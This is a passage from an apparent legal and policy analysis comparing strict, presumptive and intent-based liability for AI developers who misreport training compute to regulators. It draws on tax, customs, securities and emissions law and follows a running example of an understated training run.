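Some errors remain even after careful work, so strict liability without a margin would punish developers for the limits of their instruments. Allowing errors within a set margin, regardless of the developer's best judgement, would solve much of this problem. The table applies two possible margins to the running example, each a percentage of the reported figure.

| Cause of the error | Reported figure (true figure: 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP) | Error as a share of the report | Liable with a 10 per cent margin? | Liable with a 30 per cent margin? |
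|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring utilisation as 38 per cent | 1.03 × 10^25 | 5 per cent | No | No |
| Assuming 33 per cent | 8.9 × 10^24 | 21 per cent | Yes | No |
| Assuming 30 per cent | 8.1 × 10^24 | 33 per cent | Yes | Yes |
| Using half the correct peak speed | 5.4 × 10^24 | 100 per cent | Yes | Yes |

With the Commission's 30 per cent margin, even strict liability would not apply to the report in the running example. A 10 per cent margin would be more useful for completed runs, because it would allow the errors of 5 or 6 per cent that careful developers make but not a larger error caused by an unchecked assumption.

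An estimate can be within the margin but below the threshold, leaving the developer strictly liable for failing to notify. Lawmakers could solve this by requiring notification whenever the estimate plus the margin exceeds the threshold. With a 10 per cent margin, any estimate above about 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP would trigger the duty. The developer could then tell from its own estimate whether it had to notify.

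Margins help less when the rule is unclear. In *Nordzucker*, the Court of Justice of the European Union refused to read the law as automatically penalizing the breach of an obligation that the law did not clearly specify. A strict penalty would therefore be hard to defend where the Commission's guidelines leave a gap, as they do for compute lost in a restart. A fair strict rule would cover only activities that it defines. It would also let developers report purchased synthetic data separately, by price or number of tokens, because they may not know how much compute the seller used.

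The wording of a report can matter as much as its margin of error. Omnicare, an American pharmacy company, stated in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. Investors sued under section 11 of the Securities Act after the government accused the company of taking kickbacks. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company omits important facts about how it reached that opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would have assumed.

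If courts read a compute law in the same way, a developer could escape strict liability by writing "we estimate" before its total. Nearly every compute figure is an estimate, so the exception could cover almost every report. To prevent this, the law could require the developer to state as a fact that the true total lies within the margin. It could also require the developer to say whether it measured or assumed utilisation. A developer that presented an assumed 33 per cent as a measurement would then have made a false statement of fact, even if it sincerely believed the total.

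### Defensive over-reporting

If only understatements carry a penalty, developers will tend to report too much. A developer close to the threshold has some reason not to, since a higher figure may bring extra duties. But one that has used 4 × 10^25 FLOP could report 8 × 10^25 without facing a penalty or extra duties, which would badly mislead a regulator comparing it with other developers.

*Allegheny Ludlum* arose from over-reporting. The steelmaker's reports showed illegal amounts of zinc in its waste water. It later divided samples between its own laboratory and two outside ones, and the outside laboratories reported similar, much lower results. Further tests suggested that a chemical the company had used to prepare the samples was contaminated. The trial judge refused to consider this as a defence to liability. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reversed, because strict liability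 still requires proof of the violation, though not of a guilty state of mind. The company could try to show that it had discharged less zinc than it reported, but if it succeeded, it might still be liable for poor monitoring.

A compute law could treat overstatements the same way. A developer that reports 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP when it used 9 × 10^24 would owe no penalty for neglecting duties that never applied, but it could owe one for the wrong figure. The judges thought over-reporting was almost certainly involuntary because it exposed the company to fines. That reasoning does not apply to a developer well above the threshold, which has nothing to lose by exaggerating.

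However, penalties in both directions would undermine one of the arguments for strict liability, because a developer could no longer protect itself by reporting a cautiously high figure. In the running example, the cautious figure of 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP would fall outside a 10 per cent margin. One solution is to ask for two numbers, a best estimate for comparing models and an upper limit for deciding which duties apply. The developer could be as cautious as it liked with the upper limit. A wrong best estimate would still carry a penalty, but a small one if the regulator already knew from the upper limit that the model might have crossed the threshold.

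### Fines and small developers

Strict liability is harder on small companies, which may have only one engineer to calculate training compute and no lawyer to check the definition. The EU threshold exempts most small firms. But if one spent $7 million renting chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP, a fixed fine of $1 million would equal a seventh of its training cost. A lower reporting threshold would also cover smaller firms.

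A law can impose liability regardless of fault and still let courts consider fault when they set the fine. Under the Clean Water Act, a court must weigh the seriousness of the violation, the money the company saved, its past violations, its efforts to comply and the effect of the penalty on its business. Allegheny Ludlum faced a maximum fine of $28.05 million for 1,122 days of violations. The trial judge estimated that the company had gained $4.1 million by delaying or avoiding spending, and doubled that to reach a fine of $8.2 million. The appeals court accepted the doubling but ordered a new calculation, partly because the 12.73 per cent interest rate used to estimate the gain might have greatly exaggerated it.

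A regulator could calculate a compute fine similarly, starting from the cost of the evaluations that the developer skipped. If those evaluations would have cost $400,000, doubling that gives a fine of $800,000, which could be reduced for an honest mistake or a small company. An error that changed no duty might bring only a nominal fine. Adjusting fines this way is fairer than charging a fixed amount, but it brings back some of the argument about fault that strict liability is meant to avoid. A fixed charge for each 10^24 FLOP outside the margin, like the emissions penalty, would be quicker to apply but harsher on unlucky developers.

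### Free correction

Strict liability gives a developer that discovers an old error a reason not to disclose it, because the disclosure would prove the violation. Ramakrishnan warns that tort liability can discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and the same incentive could discourage internal audits of compute figures. Defenders of strict liability usually reply that developers should be allowed to correct their figures without a penalty. American water regulations require a company to report an inaccuracy promptly after becoming aware of it, and failing to do so is a separate violation.

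If developers can correct their reports without penalty, one could file a low figure, wait to see whether anyone questions it, and correct it only when an inspection seems likely. Hyundai and Kia restated their fuel economy and began reimbursing owners in November 2012, but only after the EPA had found the discrepancy, and they still paid a penalty. Corrections should therefore be exempt from penalties only if the developer makes them before the regulator starts asking questions.

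A fixed period is easier to enforce than a deadline that runs from the day the developer noticed its mistake, because the regulator does not have to find out when that was. If the law allowed penalty-free corrections for six months after training ended, the developer in the running example could report the right figure when it discovered its error three months later and owe nothing for the original one. It would still have to notify the Commission and start the evaluations at once.

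## The case for presumptive liability

Under presumptive liability, a developer that reported a materially wrong figure can avoid the penalty by proving that it took reasonable care. It therefore has less to fear from an honest mistake than it would under strict liability. Checking its old figures is also less risky, because a record of thorough checking helps its defence.

The law has to define which errors are material. The definition could cover any error outside the error margin, and any smaller error that puts a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Without a definition, a developer might have to defend its methods over an error that had no effect.

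### The comparison with ordinary negligence

Shifting the burden of proof produces a different result from ordinary negligence only when nobody can establish how an error arose. Suppose a regulator finds ten misstatements, and the evidence shows care in four cases and carelessness in three. The shift would change the result only in the other three, where the records are missing or conflicting.

| What the evidence shows | Cases | Negligence | Presumptive liability | Strict liability |
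|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer took care | 4 | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
| The developer was careless | 3 | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Unclear | 3 | Not liable | Liable | Liable |

The argument for holding developers liable in unclear cases is that they largely control how many such cases arise. Under a negligence rule, a company that keeps few records can be safer from liability than one that documents a bad decision. Presumptive liability makes missing records count against the company that failed to keep them.

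Courts can narrow this gap by treating missing records as evidence of negligence. In *Higbee v. Commissioner* (2001), the US Tax Court did this with a couple who had claimed deductions without adequate records, according to Freeman Law's *Historic Tax Case*. If a compute law required developers to keep their logs, a regulator could likewise argue that missing logs are evidence of negligence under an ordinary negligence rule, such as the one in the EU's AI Act. Shifting the burden of proof would then matter less.

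### Laws that shift the burden

US customs officers depend heavily on what importers declare about their goods. Section 1592 of the customs statute, in govinfo's *Title 19—Customs Duties*, penalises importers who fraudulently, negligently or with gross negligence bring in goods using a "material and false" statement. The maximum penalty rises with the degree of fault. An importer that underpays $100,000 in duties on goods worth $3 million in the United States can owe up to $200,000 for negligence, $400,000 for gross negligence and $3 million for fraud. A negligent false statement that cost the government no duties can still bring a penalty of up to 20 per cent of the goods' dutiable value.

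In customs penalty cases, the burden of proof depends on the accusation. The government must prove fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and it must prove every element of gross negligence. If it alleges only negligence, it must prove that the importer made a false statement, and the importer must then prove that the false statement "did not occur as a result of negligence". The customs agency treats most first-time commercial errors in classifying or valuing goods as negligence, according to Great Lakes Customs Law's *Customs penalties for fraud, negligence, and gross negligence*, so the importer usually has the burden of disproving negligence.

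The statute also excuses "clerical errors or mistakes of fact" unless they are part of a pattern of negligent conduct. If a computer system unintentionally repeats one clerical error, the repetition does not count as a pattern. A developer that mistyped its utilisation once and copied the number into several reports would deserve the same treatment. But a compute law should not copy the exception for "mistakes of fact". A developer that wrongly believes its utilisation was 33 per cent has made a mistake of fact, so the exception could excuse most of the errors the law was meant to discourage.

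US tax law shifts the burden according to the size of the error. If an understatement is substantial, the tax authority does not have to show that anyone was careless. Govinfo's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code* sets the penalty at 20 per cent of the resulting unpaid tax. For most corporations, an understatement is substantial if it exceeds 10 per cent of the correct tax, with a minimum threshold of $10,000 and a maximum of $10 million. A company that owes $50 million but reports $42 million has understated its tax by $8 million, which exceeds its $5 million threshold, so it could owe a penalty of $1.6 million.

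A taxpayer can avoid the penalty by showing "a reasonable cause" for the underpayment and that they acted in good faith, according to Tax Notes' *Sec. 6664 Definitions and special rules*. In *Tax Court Decides Another Penalty Approval Issue in Deficiency Case*, Pugh held a man liable because the tax authority had shown a substantial understatement and the man had not shown reasonable cause. The defence succeeded in a case about the value of a conservation easement. The court valued the easement at $5,637,207, about $107,000 less than the taxpayer had claimed, but held that reasonable cause excused any penalty that might apply, according to a copy of the opinion from MSSU, a university in Missouri.

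The tax rule would be easy to adapt to reports of training compute. The developer in the running example understated its total by about 18 per cent, so it would have to justify its calculation under a rule with a 10 per cent trigger.

Tax law also offers a way to handle unclear rules. Except for tax shelters, an understatement does not count towards the penalty to the extent that the taxpayer disclosed the relevant facts in the return and had a reasonable basis for its position. A compute law could similarly protect a developer that left out the days lost in a restart, if the developer disclosed the omission and gave a reasonable interpretation of the definition.

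### Laws that excuse careful mistakes

US mortgage lenders must report data about loans and applications. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1003.6 Enforcement*, an error in this data is not a violation if it was unintentional and occurred despite "procedures reasonably adapted to avoid such an error". Lawyers call this a bona fide error. An employee's slip therefore does not make the lender liable if the lender had a sound system for catching slips.

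A lender is responsible for the accuracy of data it obtains from others, with an exception for some census tract errors. It must report the census tract of each property, and the Bureau provides an online tool that finds the tract from an address. If the lender enters the correct address and the tool returns the wrong tract, the lender has not committed a violation. A compute regulator could offer a calculator on the same terms. A developer that entered the right number of parameters and tokens would not be liable for an error caused by a flaw in the formula, but it would be liable if it entered the wrong token count.

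The mortgage rule does not specify who must prove that an error was bona fide. A similar rule on how quickly banks must make deposits available places that burden on the bank. According to BankersOnline's *First Secure Bank and Trust pays $12,375 flood insurance-related penalty*, it excuses a bank that "demonstrates by a preponderance of the evidence" that its error was bona fide, meaning the bank must show that this is more likely than not. Lawmakers who want presumptive liability for compute reports should include similar wording, since the exception for good-faith statements in California's SB 53 leaves the same question open.

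California's SB 253 shows how a law can treat measurements and estimates differently. It requires companies with annual revenue above $1 billion to report their greenhouse gas emissions from sources they own or control (scope 1), from the energy they buy (scope 2), and from other indirect sources, such as their suppliers (scope 3). The California Legislature's *AB-154 Greenhouse gases* (2025), which amended the law, allows penalties of up to $500,000 a year. But a company owes no penalty for a scope 3 misstatement made "with a reasonable basis and disclosed in good faith", and between 2027 and 2030 the state can penalise a company over scope 3 only for failing to file. Scopes 1 and 2 have no such exception, although the state must consider the company's good-faith efforts to comply when it sets a penalty.

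Compute on a developer's own chips resembles scope 1 emissions, because the company controls the chips and can measure their work. Compute used to make synthetic data that the developer buys from another company resembles scope 3 emissions. A legislature could adopt strict liability for errors in the compute a developer measures itself and presumptive liability for errors in the compute it has to estimate from other companies' information.

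Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the scope 3 requirement probably violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The court reasoned partly that companies would have to rely on suppliers' data or industry averages, which were not accurate enough to justify the requirement. It left the scope 1 and 2 requirements in force for now, and the trial court must decide whether they can stand without scope 3. The decision is preliminary and concerns the duty to publish the figures, so it does not undermine a defence of reasonable care. However, a law that required developers to publish estimates of other companies' compute could face a similar challenge.

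### What a developer would have to show

None of these laws contains a complete list of precautions for compute, but the laws and the kinds of errors that occur in compute figures suggest five things a developer would have to show.

First, the developer would need to document its method before filing the report. The document should state which activities the developer counted, which formula it used and where each number came from. US tax law has a strict version of this rule for transfer prices, the prices that related companies charge each other. A company cannot claim reasonable cause for a large error in these prices unless it had documents justifying its method when it filed the return and produces them within 30 days of a request. Having the documents before filing matters because a company can almost always find a respectable source for its number once somebody has challenged it. Lawyers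 already advise AI companies to document the factual basis of each claim about AI before making it (Pao, Brien and Quinn, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, 2026).

Second, the developer would have to keep the underlying logs. For the first year of SB 253, California's Air Resources Board promised not to act against companies for incomplete reports if they made a good-faith effort to retain all relevant data, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California Air Resources Board (CARB) Issues Notice of Its Enforcement Standards*.

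Third, a developer would need a second calculation by a different method. Under the tax regulations in govinfo (2014), the most important factor is usually how much effort the taxpayer made to find the correct amount. For a dense model, multiplying parameters by tokens takes a few minutes, so a developer that relied only on its hardware figures would struggle to explain why it had skipped this check. If the two results differed significantly, the developer would also have to show that it had looked for the reason.

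Fourth, someone who did not produce the figure should review it. SB 253 requires companies to hire an independent provider to check their scope 1 and 2 emissions, at a basic level from 2026 and more thoroughly from 2030. A compute law could begin by requiring a reviewer from another team, then require an outside reviewer once enough firms offered the service.

Finally, the developer would have to correct errors promptly. Mortgage lenders that make a good-faith effort to record their data accurately each quarter may correct mistakes before the annual filing without committing a violation. A developer that discovers an error and stays silent should lose the defence, although correcting an error does not prove that the original calculation was careful. The developer should also tell customers who rely on the figure to decide whether modifying the model gives them duties of their own. Similarly,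 under US customs law, an exporter that issues an incorrect certificate of origin under the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada avoids a penalty if it promptly notifies everyone to whom it issued the certificate.

### The running example with and without records

Suppose the law sets a 10 per cent error margin for completed runs. The developer's report of 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP falls outside that margin, so once the regulator proves the true figure, the developer must defend its calculation.

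In one version of the case, the engineers trained the model for two days on the same chips before the main run and measured utilisation of 33 per cent. They recorded the test and explained why they expected the rate to hold. They did not notice that later software changes raised utilisation to 40 per cent. They also made a second estimate from the numbers of parameters and tokens. The token log was missing a data source of 1.5 trillion tokens, so they used 7.5 trillion instead of 9 trillion and got 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. This total differed by about 1 per cent from the one based on utilisation, and an engineer from another team approved both.

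This developer has a good defence. It used two methods, it based the 33 per cent on a measurement, and its reviewer had no obvious reason to doubt results that agreed. The regulator could argue that the developer should have measured utilisation again during the main run, and a court might accept that. The defence would be much weaker if the developer had recorded the test but skipped the second calculation, because the correct token count would have put the total above the threshold.

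In the other version, the spreadsheet contains the number 0.33 and no explanation. The engineer who entered it has left the company, and nobody knows whether anyone checked the total. The developer's lawyers find that OpenAI once assumed 33 per cent and argue that the choice was reasonable. It may have been, but the developer cannot show that the engineer chose the number for that reason, or that it had any procedure for catching mistakes. Under presumptive liability, the developer is therefore liable. Under ordinary negligence, it might escape liability unless the court treated the missing records as evidence of carelessness.

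In both versions, the developer must still notify the European Commission and start its evaluations. Similarly, an importer that violates the customs statute must pay the missing duties whether or not it owes a penalty.

### Can paperwork replace accuracy?

Both versions involve the same wrong number, but the developer with the better records escapes liability. Critics could reasonably object that companies will learn to improve their records instead of the accuracy of their figures. A consultant can write a procedure that nobody follows, and a reviewer can sign a calculation without reading it.

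The law can reduce this risk by testing whether the procedures work. The Bureau's rule for data on small-business loans presumes that a lender's procedures are adequate if a random sample of its entries contains fewer than a set number of errors. Under CFPB's *§ 1002.112 Enforcement*, the lender loses this protection if there is a reasonable basis to believe that an error was intentional, or evidence that the lender did not maintain proper procedures. A compute report contains too few numbers to sample in this way, but a regulator could sample the logs behind it. For example, it could pick 50 training jobs at random, recalculate their utilisation and compare the results with the developer's figures.

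A regulator can also repeat the whole calculation from the developer's file. If applying the documented method to the retained logs gives a different total from the reported one, the developer did not follow its procedure, and the file weakens its defence. This check would not catch a developer that falsified the logs. These laws show that legislatures have been willing to excuse companies on the basis of documentation, but they do not prove that documentation makes figures more accurate.

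### Large and small developers

A defence based on documents may favour large companies, because they have compliance departments. The tax regulations address this by taking into account the taxpayer's experience, knowledge and education, and they generally treat an isolated arithmetic or copying error as consistent with reasonable cause. A similar rule for compute would let a start-up rely on a two-page note and a check by its second engineer, while a company that had trained ten frontier models would need measured utilisation and a formal review.

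Unlike a small developer, a large company may also combine figures from several teams, none of which sees the whole calculation. An older tax rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2004) generally excused errors in data from a corporation's divisions only if the corporation had reasonable internal controls designed to identify factual errors.

A flexible standard leaves small developers unsure how much care the law requires, and they are the least able to afford legal advice. The regulator could publish a short list of steps that it will accept as reasonable care, including use of an official calculator. A developer that followed them would not need to predict what a court might require.

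### Fairness when the penalty is severe

People accused of crimes do not usually have to prove their innocence. A fine for a false report is formally civil, but it can be quasi-criminal, meaning large and meant to punish. Under the AI Act, a large company's fine could reach hundreds of millions of euros. When a fine is that large, there is a serious objection to making the company prove it was careful.

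Strict liability is even harsher, but a finding under presumptive liability also implies that the developer was careless. The developer may get that reputation because it lost its evidence, without anyone having proved the accusation.

Customs law offers a reasonable compromise, because it shifts the burden only for the least serious accusation, which has the lowest maximum penalty. A compute law could do the same, with a modest fine if the developer fails to prove it took care and larger fines only if the regulator proves gross negligence or deception. European human rights law could permit this design. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), also a customs case, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may presume guilt from proven facts, within reasonable limits that reflect what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence.

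Procedure can protect the developer too. Before claiming a penalty of more than $1,000 on commercial goods, the customs agency must send the importer a notice of the material facts, the alleged degree of fault and the proposed amount, and give the importer a chance to reply. The U.S. Court of International Trade dismissed a negligence claim over gas meter parts from China because the government had not completed the administrative steps in the statute.

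Some unfairness would remain. A careful developer that lost its logs in a data centre fire might be unable to prove it had taken care, and so would owe the lower fine. It could reduce that risk by keeping a second copy elsewhere, which the regulator could not do for it.

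## The case for punishing only knowing or reckless misstatement

A careful developer that lost its logs in a fire could still be fined under presumptive liability, but not under intent-based liability. Intent-based liability would also exempt a careless developer that never suspected its figure was wrong. The best defence of exempting both is that fines for honest errors do more harm than the errors they prevent.

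### Uncertain rules, heavy penalties and guarded reports

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues wrote that the questions of which activities to count and how to report them were unresolved. The European Commission's guidelines have since answered many but not all of these questions. For example, they do not mention restarts. Suppose two developers each lose three days of training to a restart, and only one counts those days. If a court later decides that lost days count, the other developer's figure is wrong, and under strict liability it owes a penalty for failing to predict the decision. Presumptive liability would probably excuse it, but only after it had paid lawyers to prove that its reading was reasonable.

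Under intent-based liability, the regulator would have to show that the second developer knew its reading was wrong or knowingly took a serious risk. A developer that had doubts about its reading could be reckless if it hid the choice. It could remove most of that risk by saying in the report that it had left out three days.

Fault matters because the penalties can be severe. A fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover and a public finding that a company gave a regulator false information are a fitting response to a lie, but they are hard to justify when an engineer has read the wrong line of a datasheet. If the penalty is the same for both, a developer also has less reason to be honest. These points support grading penalties by fault, as American customs law does, but they do not show that careless developers should face no penalty.

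Liability for honest errors could also make reports less informative. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to submit an itemised report with 20 figures, each with a 2 per cent chance of being materially wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one figure is wrong is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent. Strict liability would therefore make the itemised report far riskier for the developer than a single total, whereas an honest developer would face almost no risk if only knowing or reckless misstatements were punished. A developer that feared strict liability might also report a range so wide that it would be true but nearly useless.

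Similar worries have changed defamation law. American courts once imposed strict liability for defamation, but the modern trend is to require fault, from simple negligence to recklessness depending on the subject and target of the statement, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court required public officials who sue for defamation to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court feared that critics would stay silent if they had to guarantee every fact.

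The comparison is weaker for compute reports, because a developer cannot stay silent when the law requires a figure, and a regulator can prevent vague ranges by requiring a single number. Fear of liability would mostly affect what developers volunteer, such as itemised totals, public model cards and early corrections. No study appears to have measured how penalties affect any of these.

Forecasts are the best candidates for leniency. In 1995 Congress limited investors' lawsuits over listed companies' forecasts. A company is protected if it attaches meaningful warnings to a forecast, and even without them investors must prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. This protection does not cover statements about the past. A compute law could likewise punish only dishonest forecasts but apply a stricter standard to reports of completed runs. The 1995 law also gave companies a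 reason to add long warnings, a habit that supporters of intent-based liability hope to prevent.

### Who proposes this standard for frontier AI

Nobody appears to have proposed intent-based liability specifically for compute figures. The nearest proposals concern statements about safety, and the clearest comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) called for a law against lying about whether a developer has complied with its own safety framework. Anthropic wanted enforcement to focus on developers that had "engaged in purposeful misconduct". It also argued that a clear legal violation would allow existing whistleblower protections to apply. However, a law against all inaccurate reports would also protect an engineer who exposed a manager's falsified report, so this argument does not favour limiting liability to lies.

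Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would prohibit "intentionally false or materially misleading statements" about compliance. It is unclear whether "intentionally" also applies to "materially misleading". If it does not, a developer could break the rule by misleading people accidentally. The company's references to lying and purposeful misconduct suggest that "intentionally" applies to both, in which case the rule may not cover even reckless misstatements.

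The 2025 framework would also give developers a 30-day right to cure a violation. This right makes sense for a missing document, but if it applied to a deliberate lie, a developer could deceive the public until somebody noticed, then escape the penalty by publishing the truth within 30 days.

Anthropic's (2026) *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, went further by proposing to extend the ban to statements about required evaluations and disclosures. Its list of enforcement provisions no longer includes a right to cure. Civil penalties for failing to conduct an evaluation, publish a framework or report an incident would grow with a company's worldwide revenue, and the framework does not make them depend on intent. These duties would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also earn or spend enough on AI. But the framework would not require developers to disclose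 training compute, so the ban would apply to a false compute figure only if the figure related to a required disclosure, a required evaluation or the developer's compliance with its safety framework.

Anthropic would have to follow these rules, so it has an interest in a lenient standard for false statements. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since turned the framework into a draft federal bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. OpenAI's position is less clear. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for a national framework that builds on the emerging consensus in state laws, and those laws prohibit unreasonable statements as well as dishonest ones.

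The FRONTIER Act, a bill backed by some members of Congress, would set an even narrower standard by banning only "knowingly" inaccurate statements. As introduced, it would probably override the states' stricter bans. On 19 November 2026 one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, outlined a revision that would preserve state laws that give more protection, but no new text had followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The EU's AI Act allows fines for negligence, so lawmakers there would have to weaken it to adopt intent-based liability.

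### Three American models

Section 1001 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to "knowingly and willfully" make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The maximum prison sentence is usually five years. The section also covers concealing a material fact by a trick or scheme, and using a document knowing that it contains a materially false statement. According to *18 USC Section 1001 False Statements*, a guide from the criminal defence firm Burnham & Gorokhov, an honest mistake is not enough for a conviction, and "willfully" means that the person knew in a general sense that the conduct was against the law.

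Prosecutors use the offence regularly. In the first six months of the 2026 fiscal year they brought 218 prosecutions under it and obtained 190 convictions, according to TRAC's *Statements or entries generally*, which draws on federal court data. Having to prove intent therefore does not prevent enforcement in general, though these totals do not measure how often prosecutors succeed when the false statement is a technical estimate.

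The Defense Production Act, the basis for President Biden's reporting order, uses a similar standard. Under the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, the government can require reports and inspect records, and a person who wilfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A developer that deliberately filed a false figure would arguably have failed to file the required report.

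The next section of the Act lets the government seek a court order against anyone violating it, whether or not the violation is wilful. A law that punishes only knowing or reckless misstatements of compute could include a similar power, so that a court could order a developer to correct a wrong figure even if the error was innocent.

Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, prohibits false statements of important facts in connection with buying or selling securities. It also prohibits omitting an important fact if the omission makes the speaker's statements misleading. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), investors had lost money to a fraud by the president of a brokerage firm, who allowed nobody else to open his mail. They sued the firm's auditors, arguing that careful auditors would have discovered this practice and then the fraud. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected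 their claim because negligence does not violate the rule. The Court left open whether recklessness does, and federal appeals courts have since held that it does. They usually define recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care, where the danger of misleading people was either known to the speaker or too obvious to miss.

Of the three, Rule 10b-5 comes closest to intent-based liability for compute reports. It covers a manager who ignored a serious warning, even though prosecutors might be unable to convict that manager under section 1001.

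### Ignorance, suspicion and knowledge

The developer in the running example assumed 33 per cent utilisation when it planned its training. At that rate, its 10,000 chips would have needed about 38 days to process 9 trillion tokens. They finished in 31 days because they achieved 40 per cent. Under intent-based liability, what the developer owes depends on how people at the developer interpreted finishing a week early.

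Suppose first that nobody connects the early finish with the compute figure. A manager calculates the total from the planned 33 per cent and reports 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP without doubting it. The developer is not liable, although anyone who compared the planned and actual finishing dates would have noticed the problem.

Now suppose an engineer emails the manager to say that the chips must have run faster than planned and the total may exceed 10^25 FLOP. The manager is reckless if they understand the warning but file the figure without asking anyone to measure utilisation. They would not be reckless if they asked for a check and the engineer replied, honestly but wrongly, that the run had finished early because fewer chips failed. Having received a credible answer, the manager would no longer believe there was a serious risk.

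Finally, suppose the engineer measures utilisation and sends the manager the correct total of 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, but the manager reports 8.9 × 10^24 to avoid the duties that apply above the threshold. This is deception, but the manager might point out that the reported figure is within the Commission's 30 per cent margin. On a literal reading this could be a defence, because the manager believes the figure is accurate within 30 per cent. A law should therefore state that the margin protects only the developer's honest best estimate.

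The table compares the results under three rules, supposing that the developer had to file the figure with an American agency.

| The manager's state of mind | Section 1001 | Intent-based liability | Presumptive liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | No offence | Not liable | Liable unless the developer proves reasonable care |
| Suspicion | Probably no offence, unless the manager deliberately avoided the truth | Liable | Liable |
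| Knowledge | An offence, if the manager knew that lying was unlawful | Liable | Liable |

### When an honest estimate misleads

In the first version of the example, the manager honestly believed the figure, but the developer could still have misled the regulator about how it reached that figure. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this problem in *Omnicare*, the case about a pharmacy company's opinion that its contracts were lawful. The company had mentioned that some states had taken action against drug manufacturers over payments to pharmacies, but the investors alleged that it had left out a warning from one of its lawyers that a particular contract carried heightened legal risk.

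Haynes Boone's *Omnicare* (2015) explains that a company is liable for an opinion it states if it did not hold that opinion or if the statement contained a false fact. An honest opinion can also mislead by what it omits. For example, the Court said, if a company states that it believes its conduct is lawful, investors would reasonably expect it to have consulted a lawyer. They would not expect every adviser to agree, so the company need not reveal that one junior lawyer had doubts if six senior colleagues approved. The Court did not decide whether Omnicare had misled anyone and sent the case back to the lower courts.

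The same reasoning applies to compute reports. If the developer writes only, "We estimate 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP", a regulator might reasonably assume that a company operating 10,000 chips had used its own measurements. The estimate could then be misleading, even if honest, because the developer did not disclose that the 33 per cent was a planning assumption. The developer would not have to mention one engineer's doubts if several colleagues had checked them and found them mistaken.

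The investors in *Omnicare* sued under section 11, so they did not have to prove intent. Federal appeals courts have since applied the case's tests to claims under Rule 10b-5, where investors must also prove fault. An intent-based compute law could likewise apply these tests and also require the regulator to show that the developer knew the omission would mislead, or was aware of a serious risk that it would.

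That may be easier to prove than knowledge of the error. The manager in the first version did not know the total was wrong, but probably did know that nobody had measured utilisation. If the reporting form asked whether anyone had measured it, a careless developer would have to either admit that nobody had, which would alert the regulator, or lie about something it plainly knew.

### Does the standard reward not looking?

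The most serious objection to intent-based liability is that it rewards developers for not measuring their compute. A company's lawyers might also tell engineers to stop writing emails like the one in the running example. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a defamation case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a speaker is reckless only if they had serious doubts about the truth of their statement. The Court conceded that critics could say this test "puts a premium on ignorance", but accepted that drawback to protect public debate. The drawback is harder to justify for a confidential report to a regulator, which contributes much less to public debate.

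Supporters can reply that the law already treats deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a competitor's deep fryer from one bought in Hong Kong, which had no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company met both conditions, so it could not use its ignorance of the patent as a defence. Several federal appeals courts have applied similar reasoning to section 1001.

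Suppose a developer's manager suspects that a training run's total compute exceeds the threshold and hires a consultant to confirm the calculation, but conceals that the run finished a week early. The developer would be liable under an intent-based rule despite the consultant's approval, and hiding the finishing date would itself be evidence of the manager's suspicion.

This reply does not cover developers who never become suspicious. Suppose pre-training took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and generating private synthetic data took another 2 × 10^24. The engineers know how much compute the synthetic data took but have never read the Commission's guidelines. The lawyers know that this compute counts but assume the engineers' total includes it. The company reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of the correct 1.1 × 10^25. Nobody has lied, taken a known risk or avoided the truth. Some American courts have combined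 what different employees know and treated it as the company's knowledge, but others require at least one person with a guilty state of mind. Under the second approach, a company has little reason to make its engineers and lawyers talk to each other.

A legislature could close much of this gap by imposing a separate duty to measure. Since 1977, American securities law has similarly required listed companies to keep reasonably detailed and accurate books and maintain adequate internal controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission can enforce these duties in a civil case without proving intent, but criminal liability requires knowing misconduct. A compute law could require developers to measure utilisation, calculate the total by a second method where possible, and have an engineer and a lawyer check together which activities the total includes. A developer that skipped a step would owe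 a modest fine even if its figure was correct, while the severe penalties for a false figure would still require knowledge or recklessness.

These duties would make some carelessness punishable, so a supporter of the standard who objects to any penalty without proof of intent would have to reject them. In the running example, the developer whose manager suspected nothing would owe the modest fine for failing to measure utilisation, but no penalty for reporting 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

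## Whether wrong figures would be caught, and what penalties would deter them

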